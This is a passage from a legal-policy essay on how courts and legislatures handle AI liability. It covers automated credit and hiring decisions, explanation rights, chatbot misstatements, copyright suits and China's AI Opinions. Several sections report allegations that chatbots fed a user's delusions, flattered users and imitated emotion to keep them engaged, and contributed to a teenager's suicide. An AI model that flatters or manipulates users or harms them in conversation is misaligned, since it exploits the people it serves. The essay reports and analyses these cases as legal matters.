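The SCHUFA judgment is also useful beyond credit, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as another example of an automated decision. If a program ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, the employer has drawn strongly on the ranking to reject the other 950, even though a human chose among the 50.

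The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. It clearly applies if a bank refuses 98 in every 100 people with low scores. It is less clear whether it applies if another bank refuses 60 in every 100 after an employee has checked each applicant's income and debts. The same score might then count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second. A credit agency's duties would depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know unless its contracts require them to tell it.

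A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each automated result. In April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence in a case against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the judges found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court on this point.

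In linked rulings, the Amsterdam judges also treated several less drastic processes as automated decisions, including how Uber and its competitor Ola allocated rides. Ola's drivers had also asked about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A program that allocates every ride largely determines a driver's income, even though a single ride is worth little.

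For deployers, the norm is that human review counts only if the reviewer can change the result in practice. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case and sees only the score probably cannot. A company can check this by recording how often its reviewers disagree with the program, but a low rate could also mean that the program is usually right.

### What explanation a person is owed

A second CJEU case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too poor a risk. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given some social and demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient in October 2019, but the city authority responsible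 for enforcing the ruling thought the company had done enough.

CK went to another court, which asked an expert what information she needed. The expert said she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year, so that she could check its answer. The company's account seemed wrong, because it suggested that she was creditworthy although the score used against her showed the opposite.

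In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, and the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

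For example, a lender might say that an applicant scored 480, that it required 500, and that two more years at the same address would have raised the score to 510. This is much more useful to the applicant than an equation with 40 variables. But a company could choose a harmless factor and leave out a troubling one, so the explanation must also identify the other data that mattered. In the Finnish case, the lender would have had to tell the man that his sex and first language counted against him, revealing the discrimination at once.

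The explanation may still contain trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

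According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the Amsterdam judges were stricter and held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. A Dutch court would now have to weigh the two interests under the CJEU's later judgment, although it could reach the same result. When Uber did not comply, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay 584,000 euros, plus 4,000 for each further day. Uber could afford the daily penalty, which would come to almost 1.5 million euros in a year, but it is still more pressure than the Dutch equality body could put on Meta with an advisory ruling.

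A lender can follow these rulings by preparing a short explanation before it refuses anyone. The explanation should name the main data, say how each affected the result and give at least one realistic change that would have led to a different one. It is still unclear how much a person will see after a court has weighed a genuine secret, because that depends on the case. This makes the duty a standard in Kaplow's sense, and CK's experience shows the drawback, since few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as she did. She won her first ruling in 2019, and more than five years later courts were still working out what it obliged the company to tell her.

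### A death and the question of speech

The case involving the most serious harm produced an important preliminary ruling but no final one. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after using it to talk with AI characters. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

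Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all the claims. It compared talking with its characters to meeting computer-controlled characters in a video game, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). This defence mattered because a company that wins on it early may avoid disclosing internal documents or facing a jury.

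In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, rejected most of the requests to dismiss the case. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage (order quoted in Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a compilation of court records). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the defence again.

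The free-speech group FIRE called Judge Conway's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the think tank AEI, also disagreed with the result. The critics have a point, because people read a chatbot's words much as they read other text, and Conway did not say what the words might be if not speech. But calling the output speech would not have ended the case, because American courts hold people liable for some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation, and several of Garcia's claims did not concern the chatbot's words.

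Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of product liability insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions within it. She pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems. Product liability may apply without proof of carelessness. The Hangzhou judges later refused to apply it to a chatbot.

The two sides in Garcia's case told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and she permanently withdrew the case on 15 October, before it reached trial. The terms are not on the court record. Three other family suits against the company ended in the same month, and at least one was part of the same global settlement. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported that it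 had significant revenue problems as well as the lawsuits. Because of the bankruptcy, later claimants may have to compete with the company's other creditors, which is the problem Shavell described of an injurer that cannot pay for the harm it causes.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of the newer lawsuits target OpenAI. In July 2026, lawyers told a California judge that about two dozen suits over suicide and other harm could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). California state courts are handling many of these suits together. As of 25 October, Moen had found no ruling holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and no such verdict was known by early December.

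In April 2026 a woman sued, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. The following week a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A court can evidently act within days when asked to prevent a specific danger, because it does not first have to decide who was at fault.

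Federal judge Richard Seeborg also refused to pause one suit over a murder-suicide while related cases continued in California's state courts. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, one of his reasons was that a company's duty to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about. It may have known that the chatbot could encourage self-harm but not that it could encourage violence against others. The first verdict in these cases therefore may not reliably predict later ones.

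Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, accusing it mainly of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas also sued that month. Like the German consumer association's suit against the beauty clinic, these claims concern what a company told the public, so a state may not need to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. Because the states filed separately, their courts could reach different results on nearly identical complaints.

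The states also object that ChatGPT flatters users and imitates human emotion to keep them engaged. These complaints would test the line Conway drew in Garcia between design and expression. Flattery looks like design because a developer can increase or reduce it through training, but it also looks like expression because it reaches users only through the chatbot's words. If courts treat it as expression, product liability might cover little more than age checks, warnings and reporting tools.

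Whatever the answer to this question, a company that offers a chatbot for personal conversation should respond to Garcia now by checking users' ages, giving them an easy way to report dangerous conversations and avoiding safety claims it cannot support. It should not rely on the First Amendment to end a lawsuit early. It is still unclear how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a school or clinic that deploys its chatbot, since Character Technologies was both developer and deployer.

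### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *AI Regulation Report*, Chelle and Ahmad (2026), two undergraduates at the University of Florida, reviewed major US cases and found that judges relied on traditional doctrines throughout. They consider the results clearest in employment discrimination, where employers remain liable for biased outcomes they did not intend. They found rulings less stable on speech, privacy and authorship, and not yet consistent on copyright.

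The distinction is useful, but their main hiring example is weak because the case, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, ended in a settlement. The court in Mobley did rule, but only on whether his claims could continue. Discrimination law looks stable mainly because legislatures and courts had decided many of its basic questions before employers used AI. Judges disagree here too on questions that were left open, such as whether older applicants can bring disparate impact claims.

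Discrimination law adapts to AI more easily than defamation law because a disparate-impact claim depends on what happened to different groups of applicants, regardless of whether a person or a program rejected them. Defamation depends on what a reader would understand and usually on whether the publisher was at fault, and both are harder to settle when no human wrote the sentence.

Chelle and Ahmad's example is Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that readers could not reasonably take ChatGPT's false output about Walters as a statement of fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, and the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, which American law requires public figures such as Walters to prove. German courts have given similar warnings and caveats much less weight.

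Within two days of the Walters ruling, Conway declined to say in Garcia whether a chatbot's output was speech at all. The decisions are compatible because Walters complained about a false statement, while Garcia complained largely about the design of a company's app. But a chatbot company should be careful about relying on Walters when a user has come to harm. A warning that answers may be inaccurate can prompt an adult to check a claim about a public figure, but it does much less to protect a teenager who has become attached to the character giving the answers.

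## How rulings spread beyond the parties

The trial court rulings in Mobley, Walters and Garcia do not bind other courts, but law firms already advise employers and chatbot companies on them. Such a ruling becomes a general norm only when others adopt it, as when a supreme court puts it into national guidance or a lawyer tells clients to follow it. Otherwise, the losing party can satisfy the one claimant and continue the same practice. An Australian government department did this for more than two years after tribunal members began ruling that its automated welfare debts were unlawful.

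### How China publishes cases as models

Chinese courts edit selected decisions and publish them for other judges to use. According to *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, the published cases differ in authority. The Supreme People's Court also writes general documents.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on later judges |
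|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A court or agency, national or local | A model, with no official definition or ranking |
| Reference case | The Supreme People's Court, in its case database | More authority than any other case except a guiding case |
| Guiding case | The Supreme People's Court, after its adjudication committee approves it | Judges should refer to it in similar cases; binding in practice |
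| Judicial policy document, such as a set of "opinions" | The Supreme People's Court | Guides judges in applying existing law |
| Judicial interpretation | The Supreme People's Court | Binding rules on how to apply a statute |

Typical cases are the oldest kind, and the court's gazette has published them since 1985. The database of reference cases opened in early 2024 and held 5,216 cases by 23 December 2025. Zhang Jun, the court's president, prefers to announce policy through typical cases because they are quicker to write than interpretations and other general documents, and because he thinks people find them easier to understand.

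The content of a case can move up these ranks. Court officials may copy a point from a typical case into the minutes of a judicial conference, and legislators have put provisions from guiding cases into statutes. The court also runs an internal platform where judges ask legal questions, and it drew on some of them for an interpretation it issued on 30 December 2025.

The Beijing bureau and the Hangzhou court that published the Liu and Zhou dismissal cases cannot instruct judges in other provinces, but national publicity gave the cases a much larger audience than their low rank would suggest. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court*, a reprint of a New York Times report, counts the Hangzhou ruling as the third in favor of a displaced worker that the Chinese government had highlighted. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says that people are now "far more willing to take up the weapon of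 the law", but she represented the winner, and figures on new claims would be better evidence.

A norm can also become simpler as it spreads. In the Guangzhou case, which the designer Wei won, Judge Chen Shiyuan, who handled the appeal, said nobody can give a general answer to whether replacement by AI is a major change in circumstances. A judge has to ask whether, in that industry and that post, the change had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. But employers might take the ruling to mean that AI can never justify a dismissal.

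Wei's employer failed this test partly because it abolished his post but created another for a designer with a wider role, so it evidently still needed designers. It said it had offered him the new post orally but could not prove it. Chen would also ask whether the work had disappeared permanently, and whether training or a transfer could have preserved the contract. An employer might therefore still win if people in its trade had entirely stopped doing the work, although it would struggle to show that a technology it had chosen to buy was beyond its control.

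### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued Opinions in 24 articles on how judges should decide AI disputes. The court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), divides them into five parts: general principles, civil wrongs, intellectual property, procedure and crime, and the courts' working methods.

The drafters started from decided cases, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报. From 2025 they went through the rulings on AI in the case database and the questions judges most often asked on the internal platform. They also studied foreign laws and rulings and consulted local courts, companies and academics. The adjudication committee then reviewed the draft line by line.

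Articles 3, 4 and 7 each deal with a question that Chinese judges had already faced, though they do not name any earlier rulings. The closest match is article 4, under which cloning a recognisable voice without the person's consent infringes that person's rights. The news site Newsgd links this to an April 2024 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court, the country's first on an AI-generated voice. Article 4 now gives every court in China guidance on a question that the Beijing court had answered for a single claimant.

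Article 3 requires fault for liability unless a statute provides otherwise. The Hangzhou judges had taken the same approach when they decided that a chatbot was a service rather than a product. In judging fault, courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the developer or provider had done to prevent harm, and what else it could technically have done. The records that helped the Hangzhou provider would therefore still help it under the Opinions.

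Article 7 covers hallucinations only if they injure someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to take prompt action, such as stopping the system from generating the statement. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. This resembles the rule for websites that host other people's posts. Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, defended the Chinese rule by saying that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every answer.

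Mr Liang's complaint in Hangzhou would fall outside article 7, because false information about a university campus did not injure his reputation or privacy. A customer in Moffatt's position would also have to rely on the general rule in article 3 and prove fault. The Opinions therefore cover defamation by chatbots in more detail than misinformation given to customers.

On defamation, they also favour providers more than the Munich ruling does, which made Google directly responsible for what its AI Overview added. The Munich publishers might still have won in China, since they had complained and Google had not compared the summary with its sources. Campact would have had to notify Grok's operator first. Requiring notice puts victims at a disadvantage, because a false statement can spread before they discover it.

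The drafters have left an exception to the notice requirement. If an infringement is obvious, courts may apply a Civil Code article that makes a provider liable when it knew or should have known about a user's wrongdoing, even without a notice. This exception is not a separate article of the Opinions, so a company that reads only the 24 articles could miss it. The newspaper also mentions two well-known hallucination cases, the Hangzhou one and another in which a court held the provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges. It reports the adjudication committee's view that companies must not take the profits without the responsibility.

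Article 7 also makes users liable for the damage if they maliciously prompt a system into producing harmful content. The provider may be liable too if it ignores a notice. The Hamm judges had left a similar question open in the clinic's case, although that question concerned misleading advertising rather than injury to someone else.

The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classifies the Opinions as a judicial policy document. They are neither legislation nor a formal interpretation and create no new law, so a judge must still base the judgment on the Civil Code or another statute. But lower-court judges have good reason to follow them, because the court that wrote them is the highest court of appeal. The Opinions help Chinese courts decide similar cases consistently, much as a supreme court ruling would, but the court can issue them without waiting for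 a suitable appeal.

Law professor 方 (2026) says in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the Opinions give judges guidance that goes far beyond what individual cases offer. He also finds parts of them hard to apply, including the test for fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models. His criticism is fair, because Article 3 lists the factors a judge should consider but not how much each one counts, so a company still cannot tell how often it must test its chatbot. In Kaplow's terms, the court has replaced many local standards with one national standard, but has not turned it into a rule.

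### What the Opinions left to later cases

A ruling published as a typical case does not necessarily become national guidance. In February 2023 a man surnamed Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman at dusk, which a blogger then used without his watermark. The Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) held that Li owned the copyright because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The court listed the ruling first in its 2025 collection of typical AI cases, *涉人工智能典型案例*.

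A year later the Opinions left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright at all and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian, a senior judge at the Supreme People's Court, said views on both questions had differed widely during the drafting, according to *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026). The court plans to guide judges first through reference cases and answers on its platform, and to write a general rule when it has more experience. Under Article 22, courts are likewise to make full use of the case database.

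This is a sensible answer to Schauer's worry that one unusual case can produce a bad norm. The Supreme People's Court can compare many disputes before it generalises, and it can leave a question open while judges disagree. The disadvantage is that the same officials choose which cases to publish and what lessons to draw from them. A company in another country cannot contest an edited summary before publication, though it can argue against extending a precedent when its own case comes up.

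The Opinions do not extend the dismissal rulings. None of their five parts deals with employment, and the statutes they list do not include the Labour Contract Law. Employers outside Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou can therefore look to consistent rulings from those three cities, but they have no national guidance on whether AI is a major change in circumstances.

The State Council, China's cabinet, addressed AI and jobs in October with guidelines that set out 18 tasks in six areas, including assessing the employment risks of AI adoption, reducing displacement, retraining workers and strengthening labour protection. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), the official summary, mentions no court cases and no limit on dismissals. The courts and the cabinet both want companies to retrain people, but this is weak evidence that one influenced the other,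 since the same political concern about unemployment could explain both. An employee who loses a job to AI will find the Hangzhou ruling much more useful than a general instruction to reduce displacement.

### Moffatt without a supreme court

No higher body has adopted Moffatt v. Air Canada as a model, so its influence depends on whether people find it persuasive, and many lawyers have. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) examine what it means for companies in South Africa, where it is not binding and no reported case has yet tested a chatbot's false statement. They consider it instructive because South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and prohibits misleading statements to consumers. They think a local court could well reason the same way, and advise companies to introduce human oversight of AI output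 now instead of waiting for the first case.

In this way, a persuasive ruling can change conduct in a country where nobody has sued. A South African bank that follows the advice will check its chatbot because of a Canadian dispute over 650.88 dollars. The decision is easy to use abroad because it is short and free to read, and because readers need no knowledge of Canadian law to understand its main point, that a company is responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot.

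A summary can make the finding of negligence look stronger than it was. Durman and colleagues report that Air Canada failed to take reasonable steps to make its chatbot accurate, but they omit that the airline gave the tribunal no evidence on this. A reader could easily conclude that the tribunal had examined the airline's precautions and found them inadequate.

Lawyers who recommend following Moffatt are easier to find than judges who have followed it. Similar results elsewhere don't prove that it spread, because courts that start from similar general law can reach the same answer independently. The Hamm judges, for example, also held a business responsible for its chatbot, but they relied on German law. For a company that operates in several countries, such independent agreement is more reassuring than a chain of citations would be, since the norm doesn't depend on the authority of one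 small-claims tribunal.

### Stating the law before the cases arrive

Lawyers can also try to write down what the law would be before judges have ruled. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, is best known for its Restatements, which summarise the case law of the American states as general rules. They are not binding, but courts often adopt them. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California held a toolmaker strictly liable for a defective power tool. The institute wrote a similar rule into its Restatement of torts in 1965, and most states then accepted it. The Restatement probably helped the California ruling spread faster.

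In October 2024 the institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The project will produce "Principles of the Law" rather than a Restatement. The institute uses this form mainly to advise legislatures and agencies, and to advise courts where there is little settled law to restate. The institute's council and its members must both approve a draft, which often takes years.

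In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, writes legal statements on new technologies. In January 2026 it opened a consultation on a draft about liability for harm caused by AI. The draft starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person, so responsibility has to rest with people or companies. Its topics include false statements by chatbots. A deployer could use a legal statement of this kind to plan its conduct without waiting for someone to be harmed.

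The Taskforce has done this before. In November 2019 it stated that cryptoassets such as bitcoin could be property under English law, and the next month a High Court judge adopted its analysis in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin. But whether something is property is largely a question of law, while whether a company took reasonable care with its hiring software depends on facts that experts cannot supply in advance. A statement about AI can therefore settle who may be liable more easily than what they must do to avoid liability.

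Schauer's objection to cases does not apply to these projects, because their drafters need not focus on one set of facts. But the drafters have no claimant to show them situations they failed to imagine. The institute and the Taskforce also lack the authority of China's Supreme People's Court, so judges are free to disagree with them.

### Robodebt, where the rulings changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme was automated but used a fixed formula, not AI. From 2015, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income. When a recipient did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayment if the averages suggested an overpayment.

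Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, at 2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads that income over all 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count 1,000 dollars of income in each fortnight on benefits, when the person had earned nothing, and calculate a debt that did not exist.

People who received these demands could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Under the law, the government had to establish what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights and could not make the recipient disprove an estimate. Carney ruled the same way in several more cases that year, and other members also rejected debts based on averaging. The scheme continued until November 2019.

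The tribunal reached a clear legal finding early, so the fault lay in what happened next. The tribunal's first tier, which made these decisions, heard social security cases in private and did not publish its reasons. Someone with an identical debt could not look up Carney's ruling, and a community lawyer could not easily cite it. The ruling also did not bind the next tribunal member or require the department to change how it treated anyone else.

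The department could have appealed Carney's rulings to the second tier, whose decisions were public, and from there to the Federal Court, but it did not. The welfare recipients had won, so they had no reason to appeal. The department could therefore accept a loss in one case while sending the same demands to thousands of other people. A private company gets a similar result by settling the claims it expects to lose, but the department did not need to settle.

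Publication might not have been enough. Government lawyers warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation. Carney explained the legal problem in an academic article in 2018, and legal aid lawyers and journalists criticised the scheme publicly. The department already had this information, but there was no decision that it had to apply to everybody.

That nearly happened only when people went to the Federal Court. In one early case, the government reduced the claimant's debt to zero before any judgment. It then conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the court declared her debt invalid with the government's agreement. Days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it promised to refund about 721 million dollars. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain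 evidence, later recommended publishing first-tier social security decisions that raise significant points of law.

### Willing and unwilling deployers

Moffatt and Carney's rulings had almost the same formal authority. Each decided one dispute, bound no later tribunal member and went no further on appeal. Moffatt spread because anyone could read it, its main point could be stated in one sentence, and other companies could follow it cheaply. A bank loses little by correcting its chatbot, and its lawyers have good reason to tell it about a ruling that might affect it.

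These advantages are enough when deployers are willing to comply once they know what is expected of them. They did not stop Meta from rejecting the findings on its job advertisements, and a published version of Carney's rulings might not have stopped a department that was counting on the savings. When a deployer profits from the practice, an appeal court or some other body must be able to extend the ruling to people who have not complained. China's Supreme People's Court can do this without an appeal, but it chooses which rulings to extend and so far has not chosen the ones on dismissal.

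## How long rulings take compared with legislation

Among the AI disputes with known dates, the quickest first ruling took seven weeks and the slowest took two and a half years. Two large American lawsuits have run for longer than that without a ruling on their main question. Legislatures have mostly taken even longer, although the EU and Canada began writing their laws before nearly all of these disputes arose.

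### Months to a ruling and months to a statute

The first table counts from the event behind each dispute or, for the last three American cases, from the first formal complaint.

| Dispute | Clock starts | Months to first ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's post about Campact, Hamburg | Post, August 2025 | Under 2 | Provisional order only |
| The false university campus, Hangzhou | Chatbot's answer, June 2025 | About 6 | Final; neither side appealed |
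| Zhou's dismissal, Hangzhou | Dismissal, January 2025 | Under 8, in arbitration | Final after about 15 |
| LVL80, Sydney | Dismissal, late 2025 | About 12 at most | No appeal known |
| The beauty clinic, Hamm | Chatbot's answers, April 2025 | About 13 | Open to appeal |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Chatbot's answer, November 2022 | 15 | Final |
| The designer in Rome | Dismissal, May 2023 | About 30 | No appeal known |
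| Politico | First grievance, August 2024 | 15 | Remedy agreed after about 21 |
| Mobley v. Workday | Lawsuit, February 2023 | About 17, on whether a software company can be an employer's agent | No finding on discrimination after 45 |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Lawsuit, December 2023 | None on whether the training was lawful | Pending after 35 |

Some of this time passed before anyone filed a case. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision records that Moffatt and Air Canada were still exchanging emails in February 2023, so the tribunal probably had the claim for less than a year. Appeals add time after the first ruling. Zhejiang Daily's *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026), a newspaper investigation of AI and jobs, dates Zhou's dismissal to January 2025, and EHangzhou reports that the company challenged the arbitrators' decision in court that August. Zhou won at arbitration within eight months of his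 dismissal but waited about eight more for a final ruling, which gave him more than 260,000 yuan.

The Rome judge was slower partly because the case depended on the company's finances and staffing over several years. One witness worked at the company until 19 months after the dismissal. Three months after the ruling, news of it reached OECD's *Italian Court Rules AI-Driven Employee Dismissal Lawful* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary says the designer's job became redundant because of AI tools, and omits the unpaid rent and lost investment.

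| Measure | Proposed | Passed | Months from proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | 45 for the first bans; 79 for duties on hiring and credit systems, originally 63 |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | 33 for the narrower law that replaced it; originally 22 |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | June 2022 | Never | Lapsed after 31 |

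The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The duties that matter most to employers and lenders, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the Act were late.

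Colorado passed its law in about five weeks. From February 2026, the law was due to require developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on telling people about automated decisions. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Any Colorado employer that spent 2025 preparing for the original duty of care was preparing for a rule that never took effect.

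Canada's federal government introduced its AI bill five months before Moffatt asked about bereavement fares. Parliament was still considering it when Rivers gave his ruling, and it lapsed 11 months later, when the parliamentary session ended. The bill concentrated on "high-impact" systems, so it might not have covered a refund chatbot even if it had passed.

China's Supreme People's Court was faster than any of these legislatures except Colorado's. Its officials began collecting rulings for the AI Opinions in 2025 and issued the Opinions in September 2026, at most 21 months later. A statute may follow. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June that the State Council was working on "comprehensive legislation" while AI cases multiplied in the courts.

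### One party's answer and everyone's duty

Most of the rulings came sooner than the statutes, but the times in the two tables aren't directly comparable because rulings and statutes differ in how many organisations they cover. After 15 months, Rivers had answered one question for one passenger, and no other airline had to do anything. When the EU's postponed duties take effect, they will apply to every employer that screens applicants with AI in the 27 member countries, including employers nobody has sued.

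Rulings that other courts must follow are more comparable to statutes, but they take much longer. In May 2020 Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a small company that had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a rival search tool. The federal appeals court for the region ruled on 29 September 2026, almost 77 months later. The AI Act will have taken two months longer than that to bring its hiring and credit duties into effect, but the ruling binds federal courts in only three states and the US Virgin Islands.

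Judges must also wait for a case, as Rachlinski pointed out, and by then companies may have followed the same practice for years. A legislature can begin earlier, and companies can read the draft and prepare. The draft helps them only if the final law resembles it and takes effect on schedule, neither of which happened in Colorado.

Even when a statute applies, a court may still need to interpret it. The EU passed the GDPR in 2016, but the CJEU did not explain the right to information that CK relied on until 2025. The AI Act also contains broad standards, such as "appropriate" levels of accuracy, and the total wait for clarity on these is the time the legislature takes plus the time the court takes.

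### When delay changes the answer

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), Georgetown University law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that slow courts delay rulings and also make judges less likely to forbid a disputed practice. He says companies keep investing in the practice while the case continues, so by the time a judge is ready to rule, forbidding it could damage a large part of the economy. Few judges will want to do that if the law allows another result, and he thinks the law allows either result on most of the important legal questions about AI.

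Wilf-Townsend's main example is the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By May 2026 the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries, and the case was still far from a trial decision. In the first months of the year the docket had grown from entry 1,082, a request for Microsoft to produce logs from its Copilot assistant, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. Over the first quarter, meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would rank 25th among national economies.

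He doesn't think delay always favours AI companies. A hospital that cannot tell whether it would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to use it, even if the tool would help patients. Delay preserves whatever people are already doing, so model training continues while some medical uses don't begin.

Copyright is a good test of this argument because, by one count he cites, 105 copyright suits had been filed against AI companies, and a few have produced rulings. The New York Times case supports his point about speed. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, by the writers' group Authors Alliance, described the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft as still pending in November 2026.

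Bartz v. Anthropic supports it less well. Three authors sued in August 2024, and ten months later Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for 1.5 billion dollars, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. A federal judge can therefore decide a new and difficult question about AI faster than Rivers decided a dispute over a plane ticket. But because the case settled, no appeal court will review Alsup's reasoning in it.

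Wilf-Townsend reads Bartz as evidence that judges avoid the most damaging conclusion, since Alsup imposed liability on the narrower ground of piracy. ROSS also fits his theory, because the company had closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and the judges could rule against it without threatening any investment.

Both cases also have a simpler explanation. Alsup may have thought training was lawful on the merits, and ROSS had copied a competitor's material to build a competing product. The appeal court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, which leaves the larger question open. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see whether a large AI company with a weak legal argument would win.

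The closest case is Kadrey v. Meta, another suit by authors. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. He dismissed the warning that such rulings would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting enormous profits would find a way to pay the authors. Meta still won, because the authors had supplied too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria, at least, does not seem to have felt bound by the size of the industry, though a judge can more easily take that position when the company wins.

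His point about payment is also a good answer to part of Wilf-Townsend's argument. A judge who finds that a company broke the law doesn't always have to order it to stop. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept growing. Payment is a weaker remedy when the harm continues afterward, as it would if hiring software kept rejecting older applicants.

### Faster courts or earlier rules

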